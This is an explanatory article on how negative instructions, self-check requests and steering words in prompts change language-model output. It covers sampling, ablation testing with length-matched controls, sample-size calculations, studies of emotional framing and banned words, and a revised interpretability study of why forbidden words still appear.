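# Negative instructions, self-checks and steering terms in prompts for language models

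## What these prompt elements are and how a prompt affects a model

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to get a response. Most prompts contain a task and some material to work on. Many also contain sentences about what to leave out, whether to check the work, or what tone to take. A single response seldom shows whether such a sentence had any effect, because nobody sees what the model would have produced without it.

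A *prompt element* is a sentence or block that a writer can add or remove while the rest of the prompt stays the same. This short prompt contains several:

> Write a frank review of the attached policy memo for the head of the department. Do not use the phrase "it is important to note". Do not invent figures. Before you finish, check your draft against the memo and correct any errors.

"Do not use the phrase…" is a *negative instruction*, an instruction about what the output must not contain or what the model must not do. "Do not invent figures" is also a negative instruction, but it names a *fault*, a kind of failure that takes judgement to recognise. A *positive instruction* on the same point would describe the wanted output, for example "Take every figure from the memo". The closing sentence is a *self-check*, a request that the model examine its own draft, and revise it if needed, before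 finishing. "Frank" is a *steering term*. It sets no rule that a single sentence of the review could break, but the writer expects it to make the review more critical and less polite. A steering term can be a single word, and the memo prompt still works without "frank".

### From the prompt to the next word

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model actually predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In Claude, Anthropic's model family, a token is about 3.5 English characters long, according to the company's *Glossary*.

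For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the *logit*. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the *sampling temperature*, which is set separately from the prompt. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating a one-page review takes several hundred repetitions.

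Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the opening "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words:

| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely next token, and a high temperature spreads it almost evenly across the possible tokens. At middle settings, the same prompt can produce a different response each time.

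A prompt affects this process by changing the logits. It doesn't change the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin say that it changes the context and the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it runs. Suppose that adding an instruction to avoid the word "all" lowered that word's logit by 2, from 1.2 to −0.8, and left the other three unchanged. At temperature 1, its probability would fall from 44% to about 10%, and the probability of "the" would rise to 53%. The drop of 2 is arbitrary, and a real instruction would also change the other logits. But an instruction does make some continuations less likely and others more likely, and the forbidden word stays in the vocabulary with some probability of being chosen.

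An instruction near the top of a prompt also has to reach a word that comes hundreds of tokens later. Most current models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises them. Inside a layer, *attention* carries information from earlier positions to later ones, giving some positions more weight than others. So when the model is about to produce a number in the fourth paragraph of the review, the tokens of "Do not invent figures" are still available to it, together with the memo and the three paragraphs already written. How much weight they receive depends on the network, and the writer of the prompt has no direct control over it. (Researchers can alter the activations themselves, a technique named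 activation steering, which needs no change to the prompt.)

### Training, system prompts and reasoning

Training helps explain why the words "do not" can lower a probability. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that answers are likely continuations of questions because that text includes many lists of questions with their answers. The later stages matter more for instructions. In *instruction tuning*, developers train the model further on hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In *preference alignment*, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and training pushes the model towards the better one.

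How well a model follows a negative instruction depends largely on the examples and ratings its developer used to train it, so two models, or two versions of one model, can react differently to the same sentence. Most controlled experiments on prompt elements used models older than those in use at the end of 2026, and their results apply mainly to the models tested.

Many prompts combine the user's text with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the product's developer writes and the software places before the user's text. System prompts can be long; the one for Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its Claude consumer apps, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his weblog, where he also collects prompts from other companies.

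That collection contains all three elements. In April 2026 Willison quoted a line from OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its coding agent, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when such creatures are plainly relevant to the user's question. In July 2025 he got ChatGPT's study mode to reproduce its system prompt, which puts steering terms ("warm, patient, and plain-spoken") in the same sentence as a negative instruction about exclamation marks and emoji. Codex also has a command that keeps the agent working until it evaluates its goal as complete or uses up its token budget. The command works mainly through prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn, which amounts to an automatic self-check.

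An ordinary model produces its answer from left to right, and each token joins the context as soon as the software has drawn it. The self-check in the memo prompt tells the model to check the draft "before you finish", but an ordinary model has no separate draft to check unless it writes one out and then adds a revision. A *reasoning model* is trained to produce intermediate reasoning before the answer, and it can write and correct a draft there. One training method for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, counts among modern recipes. A program checks whether the final answer is right, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

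In either kind of model, the check in the memo prompt adds no information. The memo was in the context from the start, and nobody tells the model which of its figures are wrong. Researchers call revision under these conditions *intrinsic self-correction*. A coding agent that runs a test suite and reads the failures has an advantage, because the test results give it information from outside the model.

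### Rules a program can verify and rules that take judgement

If a prompt bans the phrase "it is important to note", a short program can search a thousand reviews for it and calculate the exact *compliance rate*, the share of outputs that satisfy the instruction. This rate measures only whether the exact phrase appears, so a review that uses "it is worth noting" on every page still complies, though the person who wrote the ban would probably object to it.

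Invented figures are harder to detect. A program can check whether every number in the review appears in the memo, but it would wrongly flag a total that the model correctly added up from two of the memo's figures, and it might miss a made-up "roughly a third". Someone therefore has to decide what counts as invented. Flattery has no particular string to search for. "The memo argues its case well" is flattery if the memo is poor but accurate if it is good, so a rater has to judge the memo before judging the review.

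This difference affects all the evidence on prompt elements. An experiment on banned words measures almost only the model, but one on flattery or invention relies on people or a second model to rate the output, so a change in the score can come from the model being tested or from the raters. Many real instructions mix the two kinds. For instance, a program can find every mention of goblins in Codex's output, but deciding whether a mention was relevant takes judgement.

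### How common the elements are

The largest count of negative instructions comes from Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*. They searched public Python files on GitHub for two widespread ways of passing a prompt to a model. They traced variables in the code to recover the full text of each prompt, and had 57,640 prompts after removing duplicates. GPT-4.1 then split each prompt into its separate instructions, nearly seven on average, and marked an instruction as negative if it explicitly told a model not to do something.

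About 31% of the prompts contained at least one negative instruction, though such instructions made up only 7% of all instructions. These figures are consistent with an average of about one and a half negative instructions in each prompt that has any, so the typical case is one or two prohibitions among several other instructions, much as in the memo prompt. Nearly nine in ten negative instructions were plain restrictions, such as a request not to make answers too long, and another 5.4% concerned the output format. Only 0.5% were the main task of the prompt.

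A member of the research team checked the labels by hand for 728 instructions from 100 prompts and found the negative label right 98.6% of the time. Six of the ten errors were restrictions that GPT-4.1 had marked as negative although they contained no negation. One example is a demand that the answer stay within the scope of the supplied information, which has roughly the same effect as "do not use outside information". The 31% therefore measures a grammatical form, and the share of prompts that try to exclude something must be higher. The sample also leaves out private commercial code, other programming languages and, by design, prompts for agents that work in long loops.

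The prompt that Basmov and colleagues found most often, 580 times before they removed duplicates, names a fault for the model to avoid. It asks for a detailed answer from a given text, tells the model to say so when the answer is missing, and adds "do not provide a wrong answer". Hundreds of programs include that last request, though it is far from obvious that a model can act on it.

The study has no comparable figure for self-checks because none of its 42 categories of instruction covers them. But Basmov and colleagues included a self-check in their own prompt for splitting up instructions, where they tell GPT-4.1 to go over its work again and ask, "Did you mark all the blocks correctly?" Steering terms have no category either. The closest technique the study recorded is assigning a role, as in "You are an expert doctor", which made up over 45% of all recorded prompting techniques.

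The better source for self-checks is a census of instructions to coding agents, programs in which a model reads, edits and runs code. Software projects keep these instructions in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for these files in 22,854 GitHub repositories (project folders for code). These were all the repositories that GitHub's search returned in October 2026 for recently active projects in thirteen programming languages with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 26.3% had at least one of the two files at the top level. Claude models divided the files into 341,852 statements and labelled each one. The main percentages come from a weighted sample of 992 repositories whose files Claude Sonnet 5.5 had labelled completely.

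Among repositories with such a file, 49.7% had a rule on verification before declaring work done. That comes to about 13% of all the repositories in the census. Prohibitions were more widespread: 77.8% of the repositories with a file prohibited something, although prohibitions averaged only 15.8% of a repository's directives. The gap between 77.8% here and 31% in *Prompts in the Wild* owes something to length, because the median set of instructions ran to 818 words and had far more room for a "never". (Whether agents obey these files is a separate matter.)

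The prohibitions include both rules that a program could enforce and rules that require judgment. Of the files with rules on commit messages (the short notes that accompany each change to the code), 7.4% forbid crediting an AI, which a text search could detect. Of those with rules on writing tests, 8.1% forbid trivial tests, so someone has to decide which tests are trivial.

The 49.7% figure depends on judgement and is less certain than its decimal suggests. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements using the same 57 subjects, without first seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on only 32–37% of them. The models agreed with one another much more closely. One human reader and 60 statements are too few to show whether Zarzycki or the models were wrong, so the figure is best read as the share of projects in which Claude Sonnet recognised a rule about verification. The 98.6% for negative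 instructions looks far better mainly because an explicit "do not" is easier to spot than the subject of a rule, and partly because the checker was reviewing labels that were already visible, which is an easier test.

Prompt writers may already be moving away from prohibitions. In The Decoder's July 2026 article *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff says the company now tries to steer its Fable 5 models through context instead of hard "do not do this" rules. Three months later, the projects in Zarzycki's census still had many such rules.

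## How to measure whether a prompt element changes the output

The usual way to test whether a prompt element has any effect is an *ablation*, which removes that element, keeps everything else fixed and compares the outputs. Counting how often people write "do not" doesn't show whether the words have any effect.

Suppose the writer of the memo prompt wants to know whether "Do not invent figures" does anything. The writer collects a few hundred memos and keeps the model version, the sampling temperature and the rest of the prompt fixed. The model reviews each memo several times with the sentence and several times without it, because two reviews would differ even if the sentence had no effect. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced each review then marks whether it contains an invented figure. If the element under test is a self-check, the writer first removes phrases such as "I have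 checked this draft", which would reveal the prompt version. For each memo, the writer subtracts the share of reviews with invented figures under one prompt from the share under the other, then averages the differences across memos.

When testing one element of a prompt, the rest of the prompt should stay identical. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put emotional sentences in front of school mathematics problems and never changed a model's accuracy by more than two points. When they also paraphrased the prompt, accuracy fell in every case, by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. A tester who rewords the prompt while adding an instruction may therefore end up measuring the effect of the rewording. For this reason, *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces its prompts byte for byte.

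Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make outputs vary less, unless zero is the setting of interest. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For example, if a model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions in a true/false test, setting the temperature to zero turns each chance into either 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

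*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. Skills are reusable files of instructions for agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four of them, and Huang made shorter versions by deleting whole sections and changing nothing else. Nine model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 56 data tasks three times under each of five conditions, for a total of 7,560 runs. Programs checked the results against fixed answers. The pass rates were all between 67.3% and 68.5%. With one of the shortened files, 20 combinations of task and model went from fail to pass compared with no file, and 19 went from pass to fail. But Huang didn't include an expert-written file, so the experiment can't show whether these tasks would have revealed a useful one.

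### Why the comparison needs a neutral sentence

Adding "Do not invent figures" to a prompt gives the model an instruction, but it also makes the prompt four words longer, and extra text can change answers regardless of its meaning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. Adding 10,000 tokens of these words changed average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on GPT-5.5 and 2.1 on GPT-5.4. Accuracy on individual questions changed far more. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, after a correction for random sampling, while it rose on others. Even ten meaningless tokens had a measurable effect.

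The test needs a third arm that replaces the instruction with a neutral sentence of the same length. "The memo is attached" would work here, since the prompt already contains that information. (Strictly, the two should have the same number of tokens, which a program can count.) If the model invents less with the instruction but as much as before with the neutral sentence, the meaning of the instruction is the likely cause. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) likewise argues that nobody can separate the effect of the content of worked examples in prompts from the effect of their length without a length-matched control.

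Huang's control was a set of instructions about office supplies, with the same layout as the real skill files and within 1% of their length. Models passed 66.9% of tasks with the office-supply text, 67.5% with the real files and 68.3% with neither. The pass rate was 0.6 points higher with the real files than with the office-supply text, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.4. Any control text might itself lower the pass rate, so a tester should report results for all three conditions.

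### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose that without the instruction 30% of reviews contain an invented figure, and that the writer wants to be able to detect a fall to 20%. Two conventions set the size of the test. The 5% significance level means that an instruction with no effect will appear to have one in 5% of tests. Power of 80% means that a real fall of this size will show up in 80% of them. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent outputs needed in each arm is approximately

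$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.37}{0.01} \approx 290$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two conventions. Libraries such as *evalci* (2026) do this calculation automatically. Smaller effects are expensive: a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 outputs per arm.

Reviews of the same memo are not independent. Some memos have many gaps that a model may fill with invented details and others don't, so sixteen reviews of one memo tend to have the same result. The intra-task correlation $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than reviews of different memos) to 1 (always the same result). With $m$ samples per task, the number of outputs needed is multiplied by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 16 samples and a correlation of 0.5, that is $1 + 15 \times 0.5 =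 8.5$, so the sixteen reviews are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Collecting more reviews of the same memo can never raise this above $1/\rho$, which is two here.

| Samples per task | Design effect at ρ = 0.5 | Tasks per arm | Outputs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 291 | 291 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 182 | 728 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 155 | 2,480 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 147 | 14,700 |

Taking a hundred samples per memo instead of one only halves the number of memos needed, so a writer with a limited budget should look for more memos before running more repeats.

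Correlations in real tests can be higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each underlying question. Its design effect is about 40, which leaves about 130 effective questions and widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. Ignoring these correlations produces false discoveries. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) built a stress test in which the average effect was zero, and intervals that treated the items as independent still indicated an effect 38–46% of the time.

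The table assumes that the two arms use different memos, but an ablation normally uses the same memos in both. Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each question, which removes variation caused by question difficulty. If the instruction lowered invention by exactly the same amount on every memo, about 145 outputs per arm would be enough, but effects are seldom that uniform. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times, and the design effects for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. For one coding model, a wording change appeared to make a difference of 27.6 points, but the result is inconclusive because the smallest effect the design could reliably detect on that model was 34.9 points.

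### EmotionPrompt and "Sticks and Stones"

Emotional sentences make a good case study because the first results were very strong. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven sentences to add to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career", and called the method EmotionPrompt. They tested it on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, and reported relative gains of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench, two collections of tasks.

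Both figures come from the best of the eleven sentences. On Instruction Induction without worked examples, the six models averaged 51.65% with the plain prompt. With an emotional sentence they averaged 51.98% across all eleven wordings and 55.24% with the best one. Three of the models, including GPT-4, did worse on average than with no emotional sentence at all. (The picture was better when the prompt contained worked examples. There all six models gained, by 2 points on average.)

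A second problem with the 115% is that it averages two relative gains, 17% with the ordinary prompts and 213% with automatically generated prompts. The 213% gain was a rise of only about five points, from 2.39 to 7.47, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert.

Picking the best wording would appear to produce a gain even if no wording worked. If all eleven sentences did nothing and each measured average had an independent random error of about 2 points, the best would still look about 3 points better than the plain prompt on average. Choosing the wording on one set of tasks and testing it on another avoids this problem. Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions and found a 10.9% improvement. But all the raters saw the same pair of answers to each question, so the number of raters does little to make up for having only 30 pairs.

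Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Sticks and Stones*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They wrote down four hypotheses before collecting data. The central one concerned the difference between praise and threats. Under one theory, praise makes a model sycophantic and so less accurate. Under a competing theory, threats lower accuracy, as stress might in a person. The researchers tested five frontier models from 2026 on four reasoning benchmarks in 28,000 trials: 12,000 with a positive framing, 12,000 with a negative one and 4,000 with a neutral one. The positive and negative framings came in three intensities. The trials were *within-subject*, meaning that the same questions appeared under the different framings, so no framing could get a harder set of questions.

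The models answered 88.9% of questions correctly with the neutral prompt. Accuracy with positive and negative framings differed by 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.42. Earlier work on the two theories had reported effects of 2–5 points, well outside this interval. Joshi and colleagues got the same estimate from three statistical methods, but the methods were almost certain to agree because there were equal numbers of positive and negative trials. The narrow interval is better evidence, and pairing the trials made it much narrower. Two unrelated groups of 12,000 trials each, with similar accuracy, would have given a margin of about 0.8 points, twice as wide.

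Both kinds of emotional framing scored 1.3–1.4 points below neutral. Each difference would be significant by itself (p about 0.02), but testing more hypotheses makes a chance finding more likely, and the p-value was about 0.06 after correcting for this. Joshi and colleagues then added a control with irrelevant, unemotional text, and its results fit the explanation that any distraction slightly lowers accuracy. They label this part exploratory because they thought of it after seeing the main result. Huang's office-supply text also scored 1.4 points below no text, and that interval also included zero. It is plausible that irrelevant text lowers accuracy by about a point, but neither experiment establishes this.

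"Sticks and Stones" is a convincing test of the original claim for accuracy on current models. Joshi and colleagues had 200–1,319 items in each cell of their design, while by their account the 2023 figures rested on 13–20. Accuracy of 88.9% left little room for improvement, but the emotional framings didn't raise it at all. The experiment can't show whether the models of 2023 were equally unaffected, or whether an emotional word changes the tone of a review.

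Zhao and colleagues tested three open models with six emotions and reached much the same conclusion. The changes were small on most benchmarks, but larger and less consistent on SocialIQA, a set of questions about how people behave towards one another. There, the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

### Other ways a prompt test goes wrong

An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions, asking each question 100 times under each prompt. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on some single questions by up to 60 percentage points, but made little difference overall. With 100 answers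 per version, the standard error of the difference on one question is at most about 7 points, so changes of 60 are far too large to be sampling noise. A writer who tries a new wording on only three questions could therefore see a large improvement that disappears when they test thirty more.

Trying many wordings makes it more likely that some will appear to work by chance. In November 2026, Bodner screened about 60 techniques on Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. Politeness and personas changed the results by at most 2 points. Bodner also screened 53 edits that had no content, and 12 of them passed when the screen had no minimum effect size.

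A result from one model may not hold even for a closely related one. In *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Wharton report (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), telling the model that it was an expert improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro but not Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless text helped or hurt different MMLU-Pro questions in different models, with no correlation between models.

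Many tests use a second model as the judge because reading 2,480 reviews is slow. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the reviews that contain an invented figure and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. A true fall from 30% to 20% then appears as a fall from 31% to 24%, and detecting it takes about 635 independent outputs per arm, compared with 290 for a perfect judge. Paying for more outputs solves this problem, but a worse one arises if the instruction changes how often the judge is wrong. A model told not to invent figures might switch from invented percentages to invented phrases such as "roughly a third". If the judge catches only half of those, the measured rate drops from 31% to 22% even though the model invents as much as before.

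The defence is to have people label a sample of outputs from *both* arms and compare their labels with the judge's. Having the judge rate the same outputs again is a poor substitute because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

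Finally, an element can change the output without improving it. Li and colleagues tested their emotional sentences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and scored each answer for truth and informativeness. With one sentence, which asks the model whether it is sure and suggests another look, the share of true answers from the open model Vicuna rose from 77% to 100%, but the share of informative answers fell from 32% to zero.

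A prompt element can also change how much time and how many tokens a model uses. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step. The instruction made reasoning models take considerably longer and use more tokens, but improved their accuracy marginally or not at all. A tester who measured only the length of the reasoning would have concluded that the instruction worked.

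## Why a forbidden word can still appear

A writer who bans a word has to name it, so the ban puts the word into a prompt that might otherwise not contain it. The mention could make the model more likely to use the word, while the "do not" makes it less likely. Which effect is larger depends on the model and on how probable the word was before the ban.

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) named the problem after the pink elephant that people supposedly picture when told not to. In one of their examples, a chatbot for applicants to British universities must not mention American ones. They generated conversations likely to lead to a banned topic and had each model write the next reply, once without a ban and once with a system prompt that banned the topic and named an alternative. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the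 topic. On a sample of 200 replies, it agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time.

| Model | Mentions without a ban | Mentions with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B after extra training | 34% | 15% |

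The paper's introduction states as a general fact that naming a topic, even to ban it, makes a model more likely to mention it. Before the extra training, only one of the four models mentioned the topic more often under a ban, and the rise was three points. With GPT-4, the ban cut mentions by more than half. The judge also counted indirect mentions, so a refusal such as "I can't discuss American universities" would probably have counted as a failure.

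For the extra training, Castricato and colleagues built a set of 162,000 conversations, each with a reply that broke the ban and a revised reply that obeyed it. They trained the models to favour the revision. None of the topic pairs in the test had appeared in the training data, and the trained models still mentioned the topics 34% of the time when nobody banned them, so the models had learned to respond to bans in general. At least in these two models, the extra training largely corrected the weak response to "do not mention".

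### Semantic pressure

Some words are much harder to ban than others. "A bird in the hand is worth two in the" has one natural ending, and a model told not to write "bush" has to give an answer it would otherwise rarely give. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how much this matters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word. Some were idioms or facts (the chemical symbol for gold), and others were common-sense questions or more open-ended prompts with less predictable answers. Rana told the model not to use the target word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

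*Semantic pressure*, written $P_0$, is the probability that the model gives the target word as its first word when the prompt contains no ban. A word can have several spellings as far as the model is concerned, so Rana adds them up:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v)\,P(\text{the word ends here} \mid v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the word as given, in lower case, with an initial capital and in full capitals, each with and without a space in front. The second factor is the probability that the token after $v$ doesn't begin with a letter or digit, which stops "book" from counting when the model is writing "bookshop". No answer can begin with two of these spellings, so the sum never exceeds 1.

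The chance $p$ that the model used the banned word anyway rose with the pressure, along the fitted curve

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At a pressure of 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and $p$ is about 6%. At 0.9 it is −0.47, and $p$ is about 39%.

| Pressure | Prompts | Curve at the midpoint | Measured violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
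| 0.2–0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8–1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The mismatch in the outer rows may come from using midpoints. If most prompts there lie close to 0 or 1, the curve should give nearly the 5% and 45% that Rana measured. The fourth row is harder to explain this way. Violations stay at about 22% from a pressure of 0.4 to 0.8 and then double, so the real relation is probably more abrupt than the curve.

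Even in the hardest cases, shown in the last row, the ban reduced the share of answers containing the target word from at least 80% to 44%. But for a word that the model would have used only 1% of the time, the formula gives a violation rate of 5%, so the ban would have made the word five times as common. The curve predicts that a ban makes a word more common whenever the pressure is below about 0.06. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends and $P_0$ counts only the first word of an answer, whereas a banned word might appear later. However, Rana also compared the word's probability directly with and without the ban, and the ban had raised it in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

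This suggests that a writer has little to gain from banning a word that the model was never likely to use. (OpenAI's ban on goblins is presumably a different case, since the company would hardly forbid a word that its model never produced.)

In longer outputs, the pressure to produce a forbidden phrase changes from one position to the next. In the memo review, "it is important to note" may be an unlikely way to begin a sentence, but once the model has written "It is important to", "note" becomes one of the most likely next words. To avoid the phrase reliably, a model has to switch to other wording early. Rana's one-word answers can't show how well a model does that, and the measurements inside the network cover only the first token of each target.

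### Suppression in the last layers

Rana found that, among prompts of similar pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65). If the ban had cut the probability from 90% to 44% on every high-pressure prompt, the model would have failed at random, and the reduction would have been the same in failures and successes. Any variation in the ban's effect would produce some gap, because the model tends to fail on prompts where the word stays probable. But a gap this wide means that the ban nearly eliminated the word on some prompts and hardly affected it on others.

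Rana then looked for the point in the network where the two groups diverge. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Each contains an attention step and a *feed-forward network*, which processes each position separately. The *logit lens* applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show which word the model would predict if the network stopped there. *Direct logit attribution* splits a word's final logit into each component's contribution.

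Both methods locate the divergence between failures and successes in layers 22–27. In the last layer, on high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the banned word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Together, these differences total about 3.2, which would multiply the word's odds by 24 if the scores of all other words stayed the same.

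These figures describe what the components contributed, but they can't establish that a layer causes the change in the word's probability. Rana tested this with *activation patching*, which involves running the model with and without the ban, copying one layer's activations from the run without the ban into the run with it, and measuring how the word's probability changes. If the probability rises, the replaced activations were lowering it.

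Rana patched 250 prompts, fifty from each row of the pressure table. Replacing any of layers 0–17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, so the ban seems to affect the answer only in the last third of the network. In successes, replacing layer 26 or 27 raised the probability by 0.24 to 0.38. In failures, replacing any layer from 20 onwards *lowered* it by 0.05 to 0.15, which means that the ban had, on average, made the word more likely. This seems to conflict with the finding that the ban raised the probability in only 27% of failures, but the choice of prompts probably explains the difference. A failed ban tends to raise the probability on low-pressure prompts, which supply few of the failures overall, but the patching test used as many of them as high-pressure ones.

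### What changed between the two versions of the study

Rana published the first version in January 2026 and a thoroughly revised one in November. The January version attributed 87.5% of failures to *priming*, meaning that the word's appearance in the ban prompted the model to say it. A failure counted as priming if the model paid more attention to the banned word than to the "do not", or if the ban raised the word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete the idiom "By the ___" without using "book". It gave the word in the ban nearly three times as much attention as the negation, and answered "book".

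Unlike the January version, the November version also counts how often the same pattern occurred when the ban worked. The model's attention to the banned word exceeded its attention to the "do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. It makes sense that the pattern is slightly more common in successes, because a model can hardly avoid "book" without using the part of the prompt that contains the word. Anyone who looked only at failures would see the pattern in nine cases out of ten and could easily take it for the cause.

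A rise in the word's probability is a better indicator because it is about twice as common in failures as in successes. But by this measure, 73% of failures still show no sign of priming. Rana now concludes that in most failures, suppression never takes hold in the final layers.

Rana listed the other errors in the first version and reran every experiment. The old code applied a normalisation step twice at the last layer, reused stored activations that earlier patches had altered, and left out the chat format that the model expects. In one published example, the ban lowered a word's probability by 0.92, to 0.82, which implies an impossible original probability of 1.74.

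| Finding | January version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at low and high pressure | 9% and 46% | 5% and 44% |
| Feed-forward push in layer 27, failures compared with successes | 4 times as large | 1.3 times as large |
| Attention in layer 27 opposes the word more strongly in | failures | successes |
| Effect of patching layers 0–17 | lowers the probability by 0.10–0.22 | less than 0.01 |
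| Main explanation of failures | priming | suppression that never takes hold |

The two versions measure the push in different units, so only the direction of that change means much. The behavioural result barely changed between versions, but the explanation of the mechanism changed almost completely. Counting banned words in outputs is simple and hard to get badly wrong. Measuring what happens inside a network takes many more steps, and an error in any of them can still produce a plausible graph.

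The January version also advised writers not to name the forbidden word, because it attributed most failures to priming. That argument has lost most of its support. The advice could still be right for other reasons, but neither version tested positive rewording or any other alternative.

### Ironic rebound

Psychologists use the term *ironic rebound* for the stronger return of a thought after someone has tried to suppress it. The standard example is trying not to think of a white bear. In people, the effect appears fairly consistently after they stop trying to suppress the thought, but much less consistently while they are still trying. A ban in a prompt is still in force while the model answers, which matches the second case, so the human evidence gives less reason to expect a rebound than the term suggests.

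*Don't Think of the White Bear*, which first appeared in November 2025, looked for the effect in nine open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, the researchers asked for a text about farm animals, forbade any mention of sheep and then added *distractor* text, such as a sentence about cows and pigs. They varied the distractor's length and type and measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. Distractors on a related subject produced the strongest rebound, and repetition helped the models suppress the word.

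The score behind these results may not separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it recently. It measures how much more probable the forbidden word is after a given distractor than after a very long one. Language models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in their context, whatever the sentence around them, and "sheep" is more recent when the distractor is short. "Sheep are common in Wales" might therefore produce a rebound too, although it forbids nothing. Consistent with this explanation, the score fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type.

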